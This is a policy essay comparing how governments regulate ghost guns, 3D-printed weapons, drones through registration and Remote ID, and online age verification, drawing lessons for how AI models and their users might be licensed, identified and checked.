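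In August 2022, an ATF rule took effect that extended the definition of a firearm to some of these kits and unfinished parts. Their sellers had to get a federal licence, add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks. Manufacturers and gun owners sued, arguing that the authority Congress had given ATF over guns did not cover kits of parts.

The Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* on March 26, 2025, by seven votes to two. Much of the opinion concerned one product, Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit. The New Republic's *The Supreme Court’s Illusory Consensus on Ghost Guns* quotes the opinion's account of an ATF test in which someone who had never seen the kit turned it into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and YouTube videos. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion, concluded that the Gun Control Act covers at least some kits. The Congressional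 Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) explains that the challengers had attacked the rule as inconsistent with the act on its face. ATF therefore only had to show that the act covered some products, and the Court did not have to decide how unfinished a part must be to fall outside it.

In August 2026 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that key parts of the rule were unconstitutional. ATF weighs eight factors, including the time, skill and equipment a buyer needs, to decide whether someone can "readily" finish a part. O'Connor found this test too vague for people to know when a piece of plastic or metal becomes a firearm. He also held that the rule violated the right to bear arms, a question the Supreme Court had not considered. His order protects the company Defense Distributed and the current and future members of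 the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, so ATF can still enforce the rule against other sellers.

It is hard to tell how much the rule has reduced the number of ghost guns. California police recovered 17% fewer of them as crime guns in 2025 than in 2024, and 37% fewer than in 2021, according to state figures in *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). The rule took effect in 2022, so it may have contributed to the decline. But California has strict gun laws of its own, and its firearm homicides also fell by 19% in 2025, so police probably had fewer crime guns of every kind to find. The figures are still consistent with some people giving up making guns once they could no longer order a kit without a serial number.

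### The file and the printer

A 3D printer follows a digital design file to build an object from thin layers of material, usually plastic in home models. Someone who prints a frame doesn't need to buy one, so a rule for kit sellers doesn't affect them. They may still buy a barrel or a spring, but these look like ordinary spare parts to the shop. The campaign group Everytown cites the case of an 18-year-old in San Jose, California, whose bedroom contained two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished guns.

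In 2026, New York tried to add a check on homemade guns by regulating 3D printers. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026) bars anyone from selling or delivering a printer in the state unless it has "blocking technology". Barros Farrar explains in *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* that the software would compare each design with a database of gun parts and block any close match. Experts have a year from their first meeting to recommend minimum standards. The requirement is due to start in 2029, but the state can postpone it if the experts find that the technology isn't ready.

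California passed a similar law in September 2026, with a larger escape clause. Its ban on selling printers without blocking software takes effect only if ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards, publishes a standard for such software. If ASTM has not done so by July 1, 2029, the state's justice department can stop checking, according to CalMatters' summary. *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that printers people already own are exempt. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) predicts that ASTM will never produce a standard, on the grounds that reliable detection is impossible, and that the law will therefore do nothing.

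Software that blocks the printing of gun parts could catch exact copies of popular designs, but other parts are harder to identify because many have the same shapes as pipes and brackets. Rory Mir of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that an S-shaped wall hanger might resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun, as the San Mateo Daily Journal reports. Strict software will block the hanger too, while lenient software will let a designer alter the gun part until it passes. According to Barros Farrar, supporters of the New York law are betting that the inconvenience will deter most people. It may deter a curious teenager, but probably not somebody who makes guns to sell and already owns an older printer.

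Other rules concern the design files. New York made it a felony to distribute or sell gun-printing code without both a gunsmith's licence and a federal firearms licence. New Jersey also restricts such files, and in February 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the dismissal of a challenge to its law by Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (Noir, *Third Circuit*, 2026). The challengers then asked for more time to take the case to the Supreme Court (*Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time*, 2026). A state can enforce these laws against a company or a website with a known owner much more easily than against somebody who downloaded a copy years ago and keeps it on a memory stick. Downloaded AI models present the same problem.

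New York also made it a felony to manufacture a ghost gun, so the ban extends into the home, but it is harder to enforce there. ATF can inspect a licensed dealer's premises, and a kit seller has to advertise, take payment and post a parcel. Someone who prints a gun at home has no customers and files no records, so the police are unlikely to learn of the gun before it turns up at a crime, unless the maker talks about it or somebody else sees it.

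## Registering drones and identifying them in flight

Flying a drone is harder to hide than printing a pistol in a bedroom, because a drone has to go outdoors to be of much use, and people can see and hear it there. But they usually can't tell whose it is, because the person flying it may be several streets away and the registration number on its body is too small to read from the ground. American law therefore requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position by radio throughout the flight.

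### The American rules

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), introduced registration for small drones in December 2015. According to *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, hobbyists had to give the FAA their names and addresses, pay $5, and mark their drones with a number the FAA issued. Those who didn't register risked fines and up to three years in prison. Hobbyists didn't have to pass a flying test, so this was registration rather than licensing.

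Much the same duty applies today to drones that weigh more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams). Lighter ones are exempt if the owner flies them only under the rules for recreation, according to *Drones* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of drones, sells a camera drone called the Mini 4 Pro that weighs just under the limit. That model accounted for 19% of the drones that FAA-funded researchers detected in their latest study, according to Unmanned Airspace's *DJI drones account for more than 96% of US operations*. Anyone can check a drone's weight with kitchen scales, but a company can also design a drone to stay just below the limit. AI developers would have a similar incentive to stay below a threshold if a licence depended on the amount of computation used in training.

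Recreational flyers must also take a short online test, the Recreational UAS Safety Test (TRUST). They can correct any wrong answer and carry on, so the test is effectively a lesson. People who fly for work, such as roof inspectors and wedding photographers, need a remote pilot certificate under Part 107, a set of rules from 2016. They must pass a proper exam to get it, which makes it a licence in substance.

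Both groups must generally keep the drone in sight and below 400 feet, and they need approval to fly in controlled airspace, which surrounds many airports. An online system called LAANC handles most of these requests. Unmanned Airspace reports 688,716 approvals between January and November 2025, 9.2% more than in the same months of 2024. Evidently, many people ask for permission when they can do it quickly on a phone.

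### What a drone broadcasts

The FAA calls the broadcasting requirement Remote ID and describes it as a "digital license plate". It issued the rule in January 2021. Manufacturers had to comply by September 2022 and flyers by September 2023. However, the FAA said it might overlook violations by flyers until March 16, 2024, because many could not get the equipment in time.

A flyer can comply in three ways. The simplest is to buy a drone with Remote ID built in, and the second is to attach a small broadcast module to an older one. The third is to fly without any broadcast inside an area the FAA has set aside for this, usually at the request of a model aircraft club or a school. If the broadcast fails in flight, the pilot must land as soon as practicable.

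| Information broadcast | Built-in Remote ID | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Drone's serial number, or a temporary "session ID" | Module's serial number |
| Drone's latitude, longitude and altitude | Yes | Yes |
| Drone's velocity | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Yes | Yes |
| Where the pilot is | Position of the controls throughout the flight | Take-off point only |
| Emergency status, such as a low battery | Yes | No |

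Anyone nearby with a suitable phone and an app can receive this message. A drone retailer who challenged the rule in court calculated the range at about a mile. The message doesn't contain a name, so a neighbour can find out where the pilot is standing but not who they are. The FAA can use its register to link the serial number to the drone's owner, but it can't tell from the number whether the owner or somebody else is flying.

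At first the FAA could give a drone owner's name to the police only to help enforce FAA rules. In September 2023 it changed its records policy, and it may now share names with any government agency investigating a possible violation of a law which that agency enforces.

The FAA originally wanted drones to report over the internet as well. Private companies would have logged the flights, and officials could have looked them up from anywhere. The FAA dropped this requirement after receiving about 53,000 comments, and acknowledged that it had not foreseen many of the practical difficulties. Without internet reporting, the broadcast is useful only if somebody within range is listening.

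### Britain's two IDs and Europe's classes

Britain separates the person who flies a drone from the person responsible for it. *Getting what you need to fly legally*, from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, explains the two IDs. A Flyer ID shows that someone has passed a theory test. The pass mark is 75%, and the ID lasts five years, according to Digital Camera World's *Drone weight rules are about to change*. An Operator ID belongs to the person or organisation that manages the drone. The operator must be an adult and must label the drone with the ID. A parent can therefore be the operator of a drone that only their daughter flies. American commercial rules also distinguish the pilot from the owner, but an American hobbyist takes a test that nobody fails and needs only one registration.

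On January 1, 2026, the drone weight at which flyers need a Flyer ID fell from 250 grams to 100 grams. The old threshold had exempted some of the most popular models, and UK CAA's *Regulator calls on new and existing drone users to learn new rules* (2025) estimated that the change could affect up to 500,000 flyers. An Operator ID is required for drones of 250 grams or more, or 100 grams or more if the drone has a camera.

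Britain also began to introduce Remote ID on the same day, starting with new drones in the classes UK1, UK2 and UK3. Owners of older or home-built camera drones weighing 100 grams or more have until January 1, 2028 to comply, according to FPV UK's *UK CAA Drone Rule Changes Explained*. For two years, many drones may therefore legally fly without broadcasting, so the police can't treat a missing signal as a sign of wrongdoing.

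The British classes, UK0 to UK6, closely follow the European Union's C0 to C6. A manufacturer puts a class mark on a drone to declare that the drone meets the technical standards for that class. The lightest class, C0, covers drones under 250 grams, and C1 covers those under 900 grams. Britain will accept the European marks as equivalent to its own until the end of 2027.

A drone's class determines how close to other people it may fly. Under the British rules, a UK0 or UK1 drone may fly over passers-by. A UK2 drone must stay 30 metres from them, or 5 metres in a low-speed mode, and its pilot needs an extra certificate to fly that close. UK3 and UK4 drones must stay 150 metres from residential areas. Most hobbyists thus face only a cheap test, while more advanced, riskier flying requires individual authorisation from the regulator. An inspector can also read the class off the label without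 having to judge how dangerous a particular drone is.

### The rules in court

John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the American drone registration requirement soon after it began. In 2012 Congress had said that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft", and had defined model aircraft to include drones flown for fun. The FAA replied that a much older law required all aircraft to be registered, and that it had merely stopped exempting hobbyists. It also argued that registration would improve safety.

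In May 2017 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for Taylor. Judge Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the rule created new duties and penalties for people who had never had to deal with the FAA, so it was plainly a new rule about model aircraft. He accepted that the rule might improve safety, but held that this couldn't override the text of the statute. By then about 760,000 hobbyists had registered, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*.

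The court ruled only that the FAA lacked the authority to create a register of hobbyists' drones. Congress supplied that authority by restoring the rule in the defence act for 2018, as the D.C. Circuit's *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2018) recounts. In that second case, Taylor challenged the Part 107 rules and lost. Congress then narrowed the exemption for hobbyists in 2018 and made clear that the FAA could also require remote identification from them. By contrast, Congress forbids a general federal register of firearms.

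The challenge to Remote ID raised a constitutional objection, which Congress could not have removed so easily. Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owns the drone shop RaceDayQuads, argued that the broadcasts amounted to constant warrantless surveillance and so violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The D.C. Circuit rejected his claim in *Tyler Brennan v. Stephen Dickson* (2022), often called RaceDayQuads v. FAA, mainly because drones fly in public view and their pilots can't reasonably expect their location during a flight to be private.

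Brennan relied on earlier cases in which the police had followed people through their phone records or a tracker on a car. The judges thought drones were different, because people carry their phones everywhere but fly drones only occasionally. An FAA survey had found that hobbyists averaged seven flights a month, totalling about 94 minutes. The judges also noted that the signal was local, that the FAA had no plans to store the broadcasts, and that only the FAA could match a serial number to a name under the rule.

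Some of these safeguards could change without a new law, and the FAA's 2023 records policy has already made it easier for the police to get names. Researchers funded by the FAA analyse Remote ID signals picked up by sensors around the country. The court left pilots free to sue over particular uses of the data, so a case over police monitoring of one person's flights for months could end differently. A rule requiring people to report what they do with an AI model at home would be harder to defend on the court's reasoning, since that activity isn't in public view.

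### How many people comply

FAA's *Drones by the Numbers* (2025) lists 837,513 registered drones in the United States as of November 2025: 453,635 commercial registrations, 371,334 recreational ones and 12,544 made on paper. DroneXL (2022) reported the FAA's earlier figures, from March 2022.

| | March 2022 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial registrations | 321,370 | 453,635 |
| Recreational registrations | 529,820 | 371,334 |
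| Certified remote pilots | 269,030 | 481,760 |
| Recreational test certificates issued | 220,891 | 1,226,168 |

Recreational registrations fell by 30% while the number of test certificates rose more than fivefold. Some of this gap would exist even if every owner followed the rules, because owners of very light drones need the test but not the registration, and the FAA counts every certificate ever issued, including those of people who gave up the hobby or took the test twice. But registrations expire after three years, and many owners have probably not renewed theirs. Compliance looks better among commercial operators, perhaps because their customers and insurers may ask to see their documents.

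It is much harder to estimate how many drones should broadcast Remote ID but don't. The FAA-funded researchers count drones by their Remote ID signals, so they miss the ones that don't broadcast. DJI made more than 96% of the drones they detected, which reflects its huge market share but may also mean that its equipment broadcasts more reliably than other brands'.

A test by SkySafe, which sells drone tracking, gives some support to the second explanation. ASDNews (2024) reported that SkySafe examined drones from seven manufacturers shortly before the FAA began full enforcement. DJI had only minor issues, Autel had "major flaws", and SwellPro, EXO and Yuneec were "Not Compliant". One EXO drone that should have had Remote ID built in transmitted nothing, so its owner could have broken the law without knowing it. The test is more than two years old, and SkySafe has an interest in showing that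 the signals need improvement, but the results do show that an observer can mistake a manufacturer's failure for a flyer's.

The sensors are better at showing how people with working broadcasts behave. Of the flights in the latest study, 5.3% were above 500 feet, where ordinary aircraft routinely fly. The study also found that 58% of operations exceeded the maximum height for quick approval, which the FAA's maps set for each square of controlled airspace. Pilots can get special permission to go higher, so not all of these were violations, but it seems unlikely that most of the pilots had it. They were broadcasting their position, which suggests that they either didn't know the limit or didn't expect anybody to act on the signal.

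### What the police can do with the signal

The GAO found in 2024 that the state, local and tribal police it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation. The FAA had published guidance on how police could fly their own drones, but none on how they could use Remote ID to find other people's.

An officer who did pick up a serial number had to ask one of the FAA's 25 law enforcement agents for the owner's name. Those agents covered the whole country and also worked on matters such as drug smuggling by air. They typically replied within 48 hours, by which time a small drone's battery would have long since run out. All seven police agencies that GAO asked about this process said it would significantly delay their response. The FAA was building a system to answer such queries automatically, and the Department of Homeland Security was working on an app to go with it,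 but neither project had a timetable.

The delay matters most for local police. They are supposed to be the first to respond to a drone near an airport, according to GAO's *Aviation Safety* (2024). When people in New Jersey reported mysterious drones, the East Brunswick police told reporters they were unaware of any FAA database for Remote ID (Fox News, *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*).

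Police can often manage without the name, however, because the broadcast also gives the pilot's position. In the sensor study, more than 92% of operations took place within half a nautical mile (about 900 metres) of the pilot. An officer with a receiver could reach the pilot in a few minutes. While a drone is in the air, police need receivers and training more urgently than quick access to the register, which becomes more useful once the pilot has left.

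On match days during the 2026 World Cup, the FAA closed the airspace within three nautical miles of each stadium, and the FBI stationed teams there to detect and disable drones. The teams detected more than 1,600 drones attempting to enter the restricted zones and seized over 700 (Putman, 2026, *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*). Authorities in Los Angeles seized 59 in 39 days (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026, *59 drones were seized by authorities in LA during World Cup*). The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the seizures demonstrated that the government "can actually identify the users". It can do so with federal teams waiting at stadiums in eleven host cities, but that doesn't show it could do so in a small town on an ordinary day.

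### Sightings and penalties

The FAA gets more than 100 reports of drones near airports each month (Shepardson, 2026, *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites*). Autonomy Global's *Certified Isn't the Same as Competent* puts all sighting reports at 1,860 in a year. In 2019 the FAA received about six reports of unauthorised flights a day, or roughly 2,200 a year, so reports don't seem to have grown with the number of pilots.

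These figures are weak evidence either way, because a sighting is often a glimpse from a fast-moving cockpit. In April 2026 the crew of a United Airlines flight approaching San Diego reported hitting a drone at 3,000 feet. The airline and the FAA later found no physical evidence of a collision.

A pilot who flies into restricted airspace without approval can face a fine of up to $100,000, criminal charges and the loss of the drone. Yet Shepardson mentions only "several arrests" alongside the first 700 World Cup seizures, so most of the pilots apparently lost little more than their drone, at least at first. *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026) reports that one of those charged was a 26-year-old Texan who was trying to film a church in Houston. In 2025 a man pleaded guilty after flying a drone over a National Football League playoff game in Baltimore.

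An agricultural drone company in the Pacific Northwest is also facing an FAA fine of nearly $290,000, according to the head of the drone maker Hylio in *Ag drone boom brings increased oversight and potentially costly fines* (Dorenkamp, 2026). A company like that has an address, customers and a certificate to lose, so the FAA can find it without any radio signal.

### Careless flyers and hostile ones

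Remote ID works well for careless flyers like the man filming the church, who buy a popular drone, leave its settings alone and stand nearby. The drone broadcasts automatically, so the system also catches people who would never have read the rules. If the police turn up, a warning may be enough to stop the flyer from doing it again.

A hostile flyer can avoid all this by building a drone from parts, using an old one, or disabling the transmitter. The message doesn't have to include a digital signature to prove it is genuine, so someone with a cheap transmitter could also broadcast a false serial number. Identifiers for AI agents could have the same weakness. A person planning an attack has little reason to fear the penalty for flying without Remote ID, because the penalty for the attack is far worse. As examples of such attacks, the judges in Brennan's case cited a drone bomb that killed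 several people at a military parade in Yemen and an attempt to assassinate Venezuela's president.

Remote ID can still help against such people indirectly. Justice Department officials told GAO that it may let the FBI distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones that might be used for crime. This works only if nearly everybody else complies. Suppose 1,000 harmless drones fly over a city in a month, along with one hostile drone that isn't broadcasting. If 10% of the harmless ones don't broadcast either, the police have 101 drones to investigate, compared with 11 if only 1% don't. Catching careless operators therefore makes dangerous ones easier to find, even though the rule doesn't deter them directly.

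The police need another kind of sensor to detect a drone that isn't broadcasting. Radar sends out radio waves and picks up the reflections, so it can detect a drone that transmits nothing. But a small drone reflects about as much as a bird, buildings hide low flights, and the police can't get the drone's serial number or the pilot's location from the reflection. Cameras can help confirm that the object is a drone, but only at short range and in decent weather.

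Radio sensors detect the signals between a drone and its controller. Police with several sensors can sometimes locate both the drone and the controller, and may find a pilot who has switched off Remote ID. Many of these sensors work only on signals they can recognise. Researchers at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University tried one near Daytona Beach airport before Remote ID existed and recorded 73 drones making 192 flights in 13 days, according to UAS Vision's *Drones Pose Increasing Risks to Aircraft, Embry-Riddle Study Confirms*. All were DJI drones, because the sensor, which DJI made, could detect no other brand. Radio sensors can also miss a drone that follows a pre-programmed route, because it may not need a control signal, and one that trails a fibre-optic cable, because its signals travel down the cable.

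Such equipment is too expensive for a city to put on every street. The police can use it to protect a stadium or an airport, where they know in advance which airspace to watch. Elsewhere they mostly depend on the pilot's own broadcast or on someone seeing the drone.

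## Setting and checking age limits

Remote ID can lead the police to a drone's pilot, but they still have to judge whether that person should be flying. Judging people in advance takes an exam or an interview, and no government could interview everyone who wants to buy cigarettes or open a social media account. Lawmakers often use age instead, because a date of birth is easy to check and hard to dispute.

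Age is a crude measure of judgement, since a minimum age makes a careful seventeen-year-old wait but not a reckless forty-year-old. The usual defence of age limits is statistical. Violent offending peaks in the late teens and early twenties, so a minimum age of 21 keeps guns from a group that is riskier than average, although most of its members would never hurt anyone.

### Guns, drones and cigarettes

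| Activity in the United States | Federal minimum age | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a rifle or shotgun from a licensed dealer | 18 | Dealer |
| Buying a handgun from a licensed dealer | 21 | Dealer |
| Getting a certificate to fly drones for work | 16 | FAA |
| Buying tobacco | 21 | Shopkeeper |

These limits don't closely match how dangerous a product is, since an eighteen-year-old can buy a rifle but not a cigarette. They also depend on who is selling. Federal law lets a private individual sell a handgun to an eighteen-year-old and sets no minimum age for private sales of rifles. Some states, including Florida, have raised the age to 21 for all gun purchases.

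The best evidence that higher age limits save lives concerns suicide. In a 2020 *BMJ* paper, Julia Raifman and colleagues found that suicide rates among people aged 18 to 20 were about 18% higher where state law let them buy handguns than where they had to wait until 21. In 2004, however, Daniel Webster and colleagues had found no significant effect of minimum purchase ages on youth suicide. The evidence on homicide is weaker still, perhaps because young people who want a gun for crime seldom buy it from a dealer.

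American courts disagree about whether these limits are constitutional. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition, and the history of young adults with guns supports both sides. In January 2025 the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi ruled against the ban on dealers selling handguns to people under 21, noting that early militia laws had required eighteen-year-olds to own guns. The appeals court for Virginia and its neighbours upheld the same ban that June. It reasoned that people under 21 were legally minors in the eighteenth century and could not make binding contracts, so they could not easily have bought guns. The court covering Florida had upheld that state's higher limit in March on similar grounds.

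### Checking a face and a card

Shop clerks judge a customer's age by sight and ask for a document if they are unsure. People are bad at guessing ages, so the rules add a margin. American shops must ask for photo identification from any tobacco customer who looks under 30, nine years above the legal age.

Governments test whether clerks enforce age limits by sending minors to try to buy restricted goods. Under a federal programme called Synar, American states use this method in random, unannounced checks on tobacco sellers, and can lose funding if too many shops fail. The failure rate fell from about 40% in 1997 to 8.5% in 2011. The testers don't normally carry false documents, so the figures measure how often clerks refuse a child, not how often they would spot a good forgery. Even so, a regulator could copy the method cheaply for AI by having testers of known age try to open accounts.

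### Checking from a distance

A company can ask a user of its website for a photograph of a passport or driving licence and compare it with a live picture of the user. This works well if the document is genuine and belongs to the person in front of the camera, but it excludes adults without documents and leaves the company, or a contractor, with a copy that is valuable to thieves.

Software can instead estimate age from the face alone. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests such programs on photographs of people whose ages it knows. In 2014, NIST found that the best program was wrong by 4.3 years on average and came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reported results from a new, continuing series of NIST tests. In a later update to that series, the leading program's average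 error was about 2.8 years on application and border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*.

An error of nearly three years is too large to separate a seventeen-year-old from an eighteen-year-old. Websites therefore set a "challenge age", as shops do, and anyone the software estimates to be younger than, for example, 25 has to prove their age in another way. The best program in a later round of this test wrongly passed 1.7% of under-age people, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. NIST runs the test on about a million application photographs, which are more uniform than selfies taken in poor light, so errors in ordinary use may be higher.

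Repeated attempts also weaken the check. If each try had an independent 1.7% chance of wrongly passing a child, five tries would give a chance of about 8%, and ten tries about 16%. Real attempts aren't independent, because the face stays the same, but lighting and expression change. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports in *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) that suppliers of the software generally recommend no more than five attempts, while some platforms in Australia allowed ten or more.

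A company can also infer age from an account's history, such as how long the account has existed and what its owner watches. Most users never notice this check, but it needs time to gather evidence. eSafety found that some platforms' systems took months to flag a child with confidence. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, has "serious doubts" about some of these systems and has opened an investigation into TikTok's approach.

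A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof lets people prove they are old enough without disclosing anything else. Suppose a government office puts a digital identity card on a woman's phone and signs it with a secret key. When a website needs to check her age, it sends the phone a random number. The phone computes a proof that it holds a card with a valid signature, that the birth date on the card is at least 18 years ago, and that the card was issued to this phone. The random number goes into the calculation, so nobody can record the proof and use it again. The website checks the proof against the office's public key. This confirms that the woman is an adult without revealing her name or birthday.

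In a simpler version, the phone shows only a signed statement that its owner is over 18. Two websites that receive the same signature could tell that they have the same visitor, so the office has to issue a batch of statements, and the phone uses each one only once.

Both versions prove that an adult's card is on the phone, but a child may be using the phone. Strong privacy also makes abuse harder to catch. If one adult sells proofs to a thousand teenagers, the buyers may look like a thousand unrelated adults to the websites.

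### Britain since July 2025

In July 2025, Britain began requiring websites that allow pornography, or material encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age checks to keep it from children. Asking users to tick a box confirming they are old enough doesn't count. Users completed more than 69 million checks on 32 services in the following six months, 23 times as many as in the six months before, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026). On the pornography sites in that sample, 68% of completed checks used facial age estimation.

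The largest pornography sites mostly complied. By June 2026, all of the ten most popular had age checks, as did 64 of the top 100. Another ten of the top 100 blocked British visitors, and the remaining 26 showed pornography to anyone. Among the 200 most popular sites, about 90% of those with high traffic had checks, compared with a quarter or fewer of those with low traffic.

Traffic fell sharply at sites that introduced age checks, while ten of the 17 unchecked sites that Ofcom followed gained visitors. One grew from nearly 10,000 visitors a day to about 25,000. Since January 2026 the number of top-100 sites with checks has been falling, because unchecked sites have become popular enough to replace them. A rule that drives customers away from law-abiding companies partly rewards those that break it, and AI companies that check their users could also lose customers to unchecked rivals.

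Ofcom also tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14, with more encouraging results. About 8% visited a pornography site in a month, and half of those children visited only sites with age checks. About 87% of visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many children met a check and left. Five children had visited pornography sites both before and after the rules began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but one of them, a fourteen-year-old who had previously used only Pornhub, later visited 25 sites. Of the pornography sites that children in the study visited, 47% had no checks.

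PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports that about 5% of children told Ofcom they had bypassed an age check, although 16% thought they could. Some children may have been reluctant to admit it. A quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had recently used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a British user appear to be in another country, but people also use VPNs for other reasons. It is easier to find a site that doesn't check ages than to bypass a check. A third of the first-page results in Ofcom's Google searches for pornography led to sites without protections.

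By July 2026 Ofcom had investigated the providers of 88 pornography services, and 73% of those services had then added age checks or blocked British users. It had fined seven providers, and the largest fine was £1.35 million. In September it fined another provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and that provider's site has since added checks (Ofcom, 2026). Investigations evidently work on companies that regulators can find, although new sites keep appearing.

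The broader aim of protecting children is further from being met. The share of children who came across harmful material online did not change significantly over the first nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026).

### Australia since December 2025

Australia set a minimum age of 16 for accounts on the main social media platforms. Since December 10, 2025, the companies have had to take "reasonable steps" to keep younger children from having accounts. Neither the children nor their parents face a penalty.

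eSafety reports that platforms removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days and over 300,000 more by March 2026. Surveys of children are a better measure of the ban's effect than these counts, because many children had several accounts and some were no longer using them. In an evaluation that follows more than 4,000 children and families, the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52.4% to 42.1% in three months, according to eSafety. The share using social media at all, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. *Australia’s teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in another study, 85% of those aged 12 to 15 were still using social media half a year into the ban.

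When eSafety asked parents why a child still had an account, two-thirds said the platform had not yet asked for proof of age, so most of these children had no check to evade. Most platforms still accept whatever date of birth a new user types in. At least one invited children who had truthfully said they were under 16 to take a check that might put their age higher, and offered face estimation, which makes more mistakes close to the limit. A challenge age is less help here than for pornography, because it would send many sixteen-year-olds to a second check that requires documents they may not have.

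Enforcement has been slow because the regulator must prove that a company's whole system was inadequate, not just that some children are on the platform. The first fine came a year after the law took effect, when TikTok was told to pay A$364,000 for allegedly failing to hand over documents (The Queenslander, *TikTok first to be fined under social media age ban*, 2026). The maximum fine for failing to keep children out is now A$109.2 million. Pressure may already be having some effect, since Meta had removed about 750,000 Australian accounts by August 2026 and more than 1.5 million by the end of November (Smalley, *Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16 accounts*, 2026).

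### Privacy and the Supreme Court

An age check aimed at children also applies to every adult who uses the service. Opponents argue that adults will have to hand over identity documents to read or watch what they are entitled to, and that the records will eventually leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had accessed a contractor's files and might have obtained identity photographs of about 70,000 users, some of whom had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age.

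Supporters reply that a website needs to know only whether the user passed the age check. Nearly all the pornography sites that Ofcom examined used outside suppliers, and some said they received little more than the result. A supplier can also delete a face photograph straight after estimating the user's age. Users still have to trust the supplier to delete it, so the main advantage of a cryptographic proof is that the sensitive details never leave the phone.

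In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025, the US Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law requiring age checks on websites where more than a third of the material was sexual and harmful to minors. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that states may keep such material from children, that checking age is an ordinary way to do so, and that the burden on adults was only incidental. The law therefore had to pass only a moderately demanding test. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that Texas should have had to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well.

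The ruling gives less support to compulsory age checks for general-purpose chatbots, because most of what these chatbots write is homework help, recipes and other material that minors have a right to read.

### Age rules for chatbots

Eight in ten British children now use AI chatbots, compared with two-thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). Lawmakers worry mainly about sexual conversations, emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. Under a Californian law signed in October 2025, a company that offers a companion chatbot and knows a user is a minor must remind the user at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. It must also take measures against sexually explicit images. Because these duties apply only when the company knows a user is a minor, it has some reason not to find out users'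 ages. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate the same month, proposed to close this gap by making chatbot companies verify every user's age and barring minors from AI companions.

OpenAI predicts the age of ChatGPT's users from signals such as their stated age and the times of day when they are active. Users it classifies as minors get extra protections and can keep using ChatGPT without proving their age. Adults who want the protections removed can verify their age through the company Persona, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. Mistaking an adult for a minor therefore does fairly little harm, so OpenAI can apply the protections when it is unsure of a user's age. Italy is stricter and requires an age check. OpenAI deactivated the accounts of users there who missed the deadline, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my age*.

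OpenAI says individual applicants to its Daybreak programme, which gives approved users models that refuse fewer cybersecurity requests, must be at least 18. The more permissive tier, Daybreak Red, doesn't take individual applications. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that applicants also undergo an identity check that includes a government document. Checking their age therefore takes almost no extra work.

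A minimum age of 18 would exclude some dangerous people, such as Arion Kurtaj, a British hacker who was 17 when he broke into the company that makes the Grand Theft Auto games. The limit would also exclude teenagers who find flaws and report them responsibly. But it would not have excluded Matthew Lane, an American student who pleaded guilty at 19 to extorting a company that holds the records of millions of schoolchildren.

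The people who might make biological or chemical weapons are mostly adults, because the work takes training, money and a place to do it. The chemist who led the production of sarin for the Aum Shinrikyo cult's attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 was 30 and had a master's degree. He would have passed any realistic age check. Stopping someone like him requires information about what he intends to do or is already doing.

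## Deterring violations that are hard to see

Authorities seldom know what people plan or do in private, but they can still catch some rule-breakers and punish them severely enough to deter others. Economists have worked out how often inspectors must check for this to work. The required frequency depends heavily on whether the inspectors would recognise a violation if they saw one.

### When breaking a rule pays

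In *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) treated breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. He argued that people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motives do.

In the simplest case, a person gains *g* by breaking a rule and pays a penalty *F* if the authority catches them. The threat deters them if

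chance of being caught × *F* ≥ *g*.

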